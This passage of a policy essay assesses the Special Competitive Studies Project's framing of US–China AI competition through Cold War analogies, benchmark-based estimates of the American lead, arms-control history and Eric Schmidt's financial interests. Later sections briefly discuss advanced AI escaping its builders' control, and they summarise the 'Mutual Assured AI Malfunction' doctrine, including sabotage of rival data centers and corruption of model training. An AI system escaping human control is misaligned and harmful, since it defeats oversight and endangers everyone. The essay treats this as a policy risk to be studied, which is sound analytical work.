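Nitze invited outside consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who raised versions of what scholars now call the security dilemma, in which steps one country takes to defend itself can look threatening to another, which then arms in response. The consultants didn't persuade him. SCSP's staff were similarly impatient in 2024, when they called it "counterproductive" to keep looking for ways a confrontation could get out of hand, a habit they described as "constant red-teaming of risks of escalation". A study that hoped to build a consensus would have to take that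 worry more seriously, since many of the people it needed to persuade would share it.

SCSP's account of NSC-68 also leaves out how the paper became policy. The staff say that it laid out the logic of American strategy for the next four decades, but they do not mention the Korean War. James Lindsay of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), whose earlier essay on NSC-68 they cite, writes in *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War* that Truman disliked the likely cost and asked for another study. The paper might have been forgotten if North Korea had not invaded the South in June 1950. Acheson himself said, "Korea saved us." After the invasion, defense spending rose to $58 billion by Lindsay's figures, more than four times what Truman had proposed, while Wilson says that the budget tripled.

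SCSP's reports are reliable evidence of what Schmidt and Bajraktari set out to do and which predecessors they wanted to resemble. Only outside evidence can show whether they judged China correctly and whether anyone in government acted on their advice. NSC-68 has the same limitation, since anyone reading it on its own would probably conclude that its arguments had prevailed.

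## How well the comparison fits US–China competition in AI

In the 2022 report, SCSP's staff compared the two countries technology by technology, so outsiders can check their judgements. They gave the United States a small lead in AI, with China catching up quickly in everything AI depends on, from researchers and data to chips. They put China ahead in 5G wireless networks, commercial drones, lithium battery production and offensive hypersonic weapons. They described these assessments as initial and acknowledged that other experts had different views.

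### The AI lead

Most estimates of the lead compare a Chinese model's release date with that of an earlier American model of similar ability. The estimates below come from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in CAISI (2026) and *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026); the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI); and Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser. Sullivan gave his figure at a forum described in The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026).

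| Who made the estimate | Date in 2026 | What it covers | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | April | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall ability | About 8 months |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2, overall ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2, cyber tasks such as hacking | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | June or later | GLM-5.2, cyber tasks | 4–7 months |
| Sullivan | October | The most advanced AI in general | About 6 months |

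All of these fit "a small lead", though SCSP's staff never defined small. It is harder to say whether China has been catching up quickly, because nobody measured the lead this way in 2022. UK AISI did find that the lead on cyber tasks had narrowed from 6–10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. But rankings change fast. The Chinese model Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News as *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). In late November, Ahmed suggested in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) that the Chinese lag might grow to as much as nine months, partly because of a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers.

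The size of the gap also depends on the test. On a public set of hard high-school math problems, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 98.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 100%. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. A test on which every good model scores near 100% cannot show a large gap, and developers cannot easily prepare for a private test. Percentage gaps are hard to interpret for the same reason. The 6% gap that Bloomberg Intelligence estimated for June, reported in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), looks much closer to a tie than a six-month gap does.

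### Other technologies and the deciding years

The judgement on batteries has held up. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a House committee, Chan (2026) counted batteries among the industries that give China an advantage in building robots. The support on 5G and drones comes from Bajraktari, SCSP's chief executive. Appearing with Sullivan in October, he listed both, along with solar panels, as technologies that China had copied or stolen, scaled up at home and sold cheaply around the world. He probably has a point about the pattern, but he was defending his own organization's view.

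Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, argues that Chinese policymakers care mainly about making models cheap to run, getting people and companies to use them, and putting AI into cars, robots and other machines. They put less emphasis on reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people at almost any intellectual task. China is also trying to make its own chips. On this view, a six-month American lead in the best models measures only the contest that American companies care about most. In the 1950s, American analysts made a similar mistake when they counted long-range Soviet missiles while Moscow was mostly building medium-range ones.

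This partly supports SCSP, whose staff warned in 2022 about technology platforms and manufacturing as well as AI research. Chan writes that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Alibaba's Qwen has replaced Meta's Llama as the most popular family of open models, which anyone can download and adapt.

It is much less clear that 2025–2030 will decide the contest. At the end of 2026, about halfway between the report and 2030, the evidence can show who leads in each area, but not whether they will stay ahead. SCSP's staff expected the world to settle on dominant platforms in these years. But Llama lost its position quickly, which suggests that AI users can still switch easily, and if that continues, no particular five-year period will decide much. The staff also thought these years mattered because China's leaders might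 take more risks over Taiwan before 2030, and test scores have no bearing on that.

### Mistaken races

Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl, who study catastrophic risks, think such warnings deserve suspicion. In *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (2022), published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists two months before SCSP's report, they argued that American experts had twice "sprinted" to build a weapon because they misjudged a rival. The two cases were the missile gap and the Manhattan Project, which many scientists joined because they feared a Nazi bomb. But Hitler decided against a crash program in June 1942, when his advisers thought a bomb would take three or four years.

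Belfield and Ruhl argue that in both cases American haste brought very dangerous weapons into the world sooner. Long-range missiles left presidents only minutes to respond to a warning of attack, and Soviet spies stole the Manhattan Project's secrets. Belfield and Ruhl expect AI to be especially prone to such mistakes because software is hard for outsiders to verify. They cite the AI expert Missy Cummings, who pointed out that a country could fairly easily fake progress and push its rivals into spending heavily to match it.

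Two cases, the Manhattan Project and the missile gap, cannot show how often fear of a rival is mistaken, and Belfield and Ruhl accept that some sprints are justified. They think the atomic scientists were right to go ahead in 1942, given what they knew, so the Manhattan Project is a weak example of bad judgement. The missile gap is a better example, because Eisenhower was less alarmed by much the same forecasts.

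The best reply to them is that anyone can test a released AI model, while the Soviet Union hid its missiles. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers within weeks of its release. American intelligence took about four years after the first Soviet ICBM test to identify the missile bases. CAISI also found that Z.ai, the Beijing company behind GLM-5.2, had exaggerated the model's performance. Z.ai had rated it between two recent versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, but it did significantly worse than an older version on CAISI's private software test.

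Open testing makes fakery much harder, but it doesn't prevent overreaction. SCSP's leaders have the good numbers that Eisenhower's critics lacked. Bajraktari agreed in October that the United States was still ahead, yet he described the race as increasingly "neck and neck".

The models that companies or armies use in secret may also be better than anything CAISI can download. In August, for example, Z.ai delayed the public release of its next model, GLM-5.3, for about two weeks of security work, and at first limited its most sensitive cyber functions to selected partners and verified users, KrASIA reported. Even China's supply of computing power is uncertain. Sullivan said that China made only about 4% as many chips as Nvidia, the leading American designer, but that smuggling and remote access to foreign computers brought its effective share closer to 40%, an estimate that could easily be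 wrong because most of it depends on secret activity.

China's intentions are the hardest to check. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, China's main national plan for AI never mentions AGI, and in its latest five-year plan China promises only to "explore" paths to it. Governments can conceal their aims, but a state project to build AGI would probably require gathering computing power in one place, and Beijing has not done that. The article also reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that Altman was using the story as a sales pitch.

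### How the rivalry differs from the 1950s

Kissinger came to think that AI differed from nuclear weapons at least as much as it resembled them. He made the point in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), which he wrote with the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison and published the month before he died.

Kissinger and Allison noted that private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons. Chan reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. The extra $3 billion that the Rockefeller military panel wanted would be somewhat more than $30 billion today, or about a twentieth of what those four companies planned to spend. A large rise in federal spending was the obvious remedy in 1958, but it would now add fairly little to what companies already spend. SCSP proposes a new partnership between government,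 companies and investors, which makes sense for work that companies neglect, such as slow basic research. It does less to address Kissinger and Allison's worry that companies racing one another will give too little weight to the national interest.

The American and Chinese economies also depend on each other in a way the American and Soviet economies never did. SCSP's staff pointed out in 2022 that Taiwan made 92% of the most advanced chips and that China could cut off supplies of rare earth minerals. Airbnb, an American company, runs its customer service agent largely on Qwen, a Chinese model. China also depends on foreign chips, and by Chan's figures its own companies supplied only about 41% of the AI chips sold there in 2025.

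SCSP proposes reducing the dependence by rebuilding chip factories at home and working with allies. In October, Bajraktari called for a "common technology stack", meaning shared technologies from chips to software. Reducing the dependence would make the United States safer from blackmail, but cutting ties also uses up leverage. Chan argues that export controls have slowed Chinese AI in the short term while pushing Beijing to build a chip industry that later controls couldn't affect.

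Finally, a missile mostly threatened the country it was aimed at, but advanced AI might escape the control of whoever built it, so a country could win the race and still be worse off. When SCSP's staff described in 2022 what losing would look like, they listed Chinese gains and American dependence on China, but no accident with an American system. EPIC, a privacy group, says SCSP also published a blog post attributing protective AI regulation to "FOMO" (fear of missing out) and "virtue signaling". Sullivan took the danger more seriously. He said he saw no difference between American and Chinese killer robots, and warned of a "race to the bottom" in which each side neglects safety to beat the other.

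### What Kissinger and Schmidt later took from the Cold War

In their 2023 article, Kissinger and Allison used the Cold War as a precedent for arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union competed fiercely but found they shared some interests, such as keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons and avoiding accidents. They banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, supported a 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and limited missile defenses in 1972.

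Kissinger and Allison thought some ideas from that period were not worth reviving. They compared calls to pause AI, or to put it under a global authority, with the failed American proposal of 1946 to hand nuclear weapons to a United Nations agency. They argued that great powers would not give up a technology that a rival might use against them. They wanted Biden and Xi Jinping to discuss AI privately, with advice from scientists in both countries, and hoped for an international agency later. They also thought AI was moving too fast for negotiations to take decades, as they had for nuclear arms control.

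The results so far are modest. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, described this as their first substantive joint statement on AI and national security. In October 2026 he said that China wasn't ready for an agreement on how fast to develop the most advanced AI. One obstacle, according to The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war*, is that Washington would be asking Beijing to help keep dangerous AI from spreading while using export controls to keep advanced chips from Beijing.

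Schmidt drew on nuclear deterrence instead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, proposed a doctrine they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, a Pentagon contractor. Their subject was superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly every intellectual task. The argument goes roughly as follows:

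1. A country that built and controlled such a system might dominate all the others, and a country that built one and lost control of it would endanger everyone.
2. Rivals would therefore feel threatened whether the project succeeded or failed.
3. Data centers are hard to protect. Rivals could bribe insiders, corrupt the training of a model, hack cooling systems or, in the last resort, bomb the building.
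4. Each government can thus expect rivals to sabotage any attempt at dominance, so it has reason not to try.

Hendrycks and colleagues thought this situation largely existed already but had to be maintained. They suggested giving clear warnings about what would provoke an attack, building data centers far from cities, and creating ways for each side to see what the other was doing. They opposed an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, which a congressional advisory commission had proposed, because China could easily spot it and would not wait for it to succeed. They also thought losing control was "highly likely and the default" if people let AI systems improve themselves at full speed.

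The paper fits awkwardly with SCSP's language of winning, because winning could mean a lead so large that China can't recover, and Schmidt and his co-authors expect China to attack such a lead. The paper is compatible with the more modest goal of keeping America somewhat ahead in chips, industry and ordinary AI, which they also recommended.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence could slow both sides and prevent a race, but probably couldn't stop AI progress for good and might lead to war. If AI projects became secure against hackers, the only remaining deterrent would be the threat of missile strikes. Overestimating a rival could also be more dangerous under MAIM than it was during the missile gap. Americans who overestimated Soviet missiles in 1958 mostly risked wasting money, whereas a government that overestimated a rival's AI might bomb a data center.

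### SCSP's influence on policy

NSCAI, Schmidt's earlier commission, has a much stronger claim to influence than SCSP. In 2021 it recommended tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment, and Biden imposed broad controls on chips and equipment in October 2022. As Transformer notes, the commission also wanted a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI. The Pentagon's AI budget request more than doubled, from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, but fell well short of that goal.

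The October 2022 controls came only a month after SCSP's first main report, too soon for the report to have prompted them. The report also could not have prompted the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidizes American chip factories, because it describes the act as already passed. Schmidt may have influenced the act in other ways. Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act*, a watchdog's investigation based on lobbying records and White House meeting logs, concluded that he and his associates played a major part in shaping it.

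Transformer lists Schmidt and SCSP among several people and groups that seem to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking on China, but does not name any SCSP proposal that became policy. SCSP's influence so far probably comes more from access and from keeping NSCAI's ideas in circulation than from specific proposals. Mississippi's governor told Fortune (2025) that he came to SCSP's large AI exhibition in Washington to meet the people who decide where to invest.

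### Schmidt's financial interests

Critics have objected to Schmidt's position since he chaired the commission. Fortune (2020) noted his AI investments and large stake in Alphabet, Google's parent company, and wrote that he and some politicians appeared to be stoking fear of China to win more federal money for AI. In 2022 CNBC reported, in an article republished by Newsio, that he had made several direct investments in AI start-ups while he was chair. According to a later count cited in PYMNTS's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Emerges as Leader on AI Policy*, his venture funds, or funds in which he had a stake, had invested in at least 57 AI companies.

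Some of the money was in defense. The Sherbrooke Record reported that Innovation Endeavors, a venture capital firm Schmidt helped found, had invested in the rocket company Astra, which the Air Force selected for a development program in October 2020. The newspaper also quoted him as saying that, in dealing with government, you start at the top and get the right words, and "either they say it, or you write it for them".

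*Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry*, by the watchdog Tech Transparency Project, reported that Schmidt's private foundation put about $17 million into an investment fund in 2019, while he was warning publicly about Chinese AI. The fund fed into Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese firm with many AI holdings. The investment makes him look inconsistent, but it also weakens the accusation that he has a purely financial reason to exaggerate the Chinese threat, since he stood to gain from Chinese AI as well.

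In the preface to the 2022 report, Schmidt and Bajraktari described SCSP as privately funded but "publicly minded". CNBC found no sign that Schmidt broke any law or ethics rule as chairman of NSCAI. Congress had designed the commission to include people from industry, and its other members included senior executives of Oracle, Amazon and Microsoft. This is a fair defense of his conduct there, but it doesn't address disclosure. According to EPIC, the government withheld all 38 pages of his financial disclosure from people who requested it under freedom of information law.

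These interests are a good reason to check SCSP's claims, though they do not make the claims false. Government testers reached much the same conclusion as SCSP's staff about the size of the AI lead. But outsiders can't run a similar test on proposals for public spending on chips and AI, which could directly benefit Schmidt's investments.
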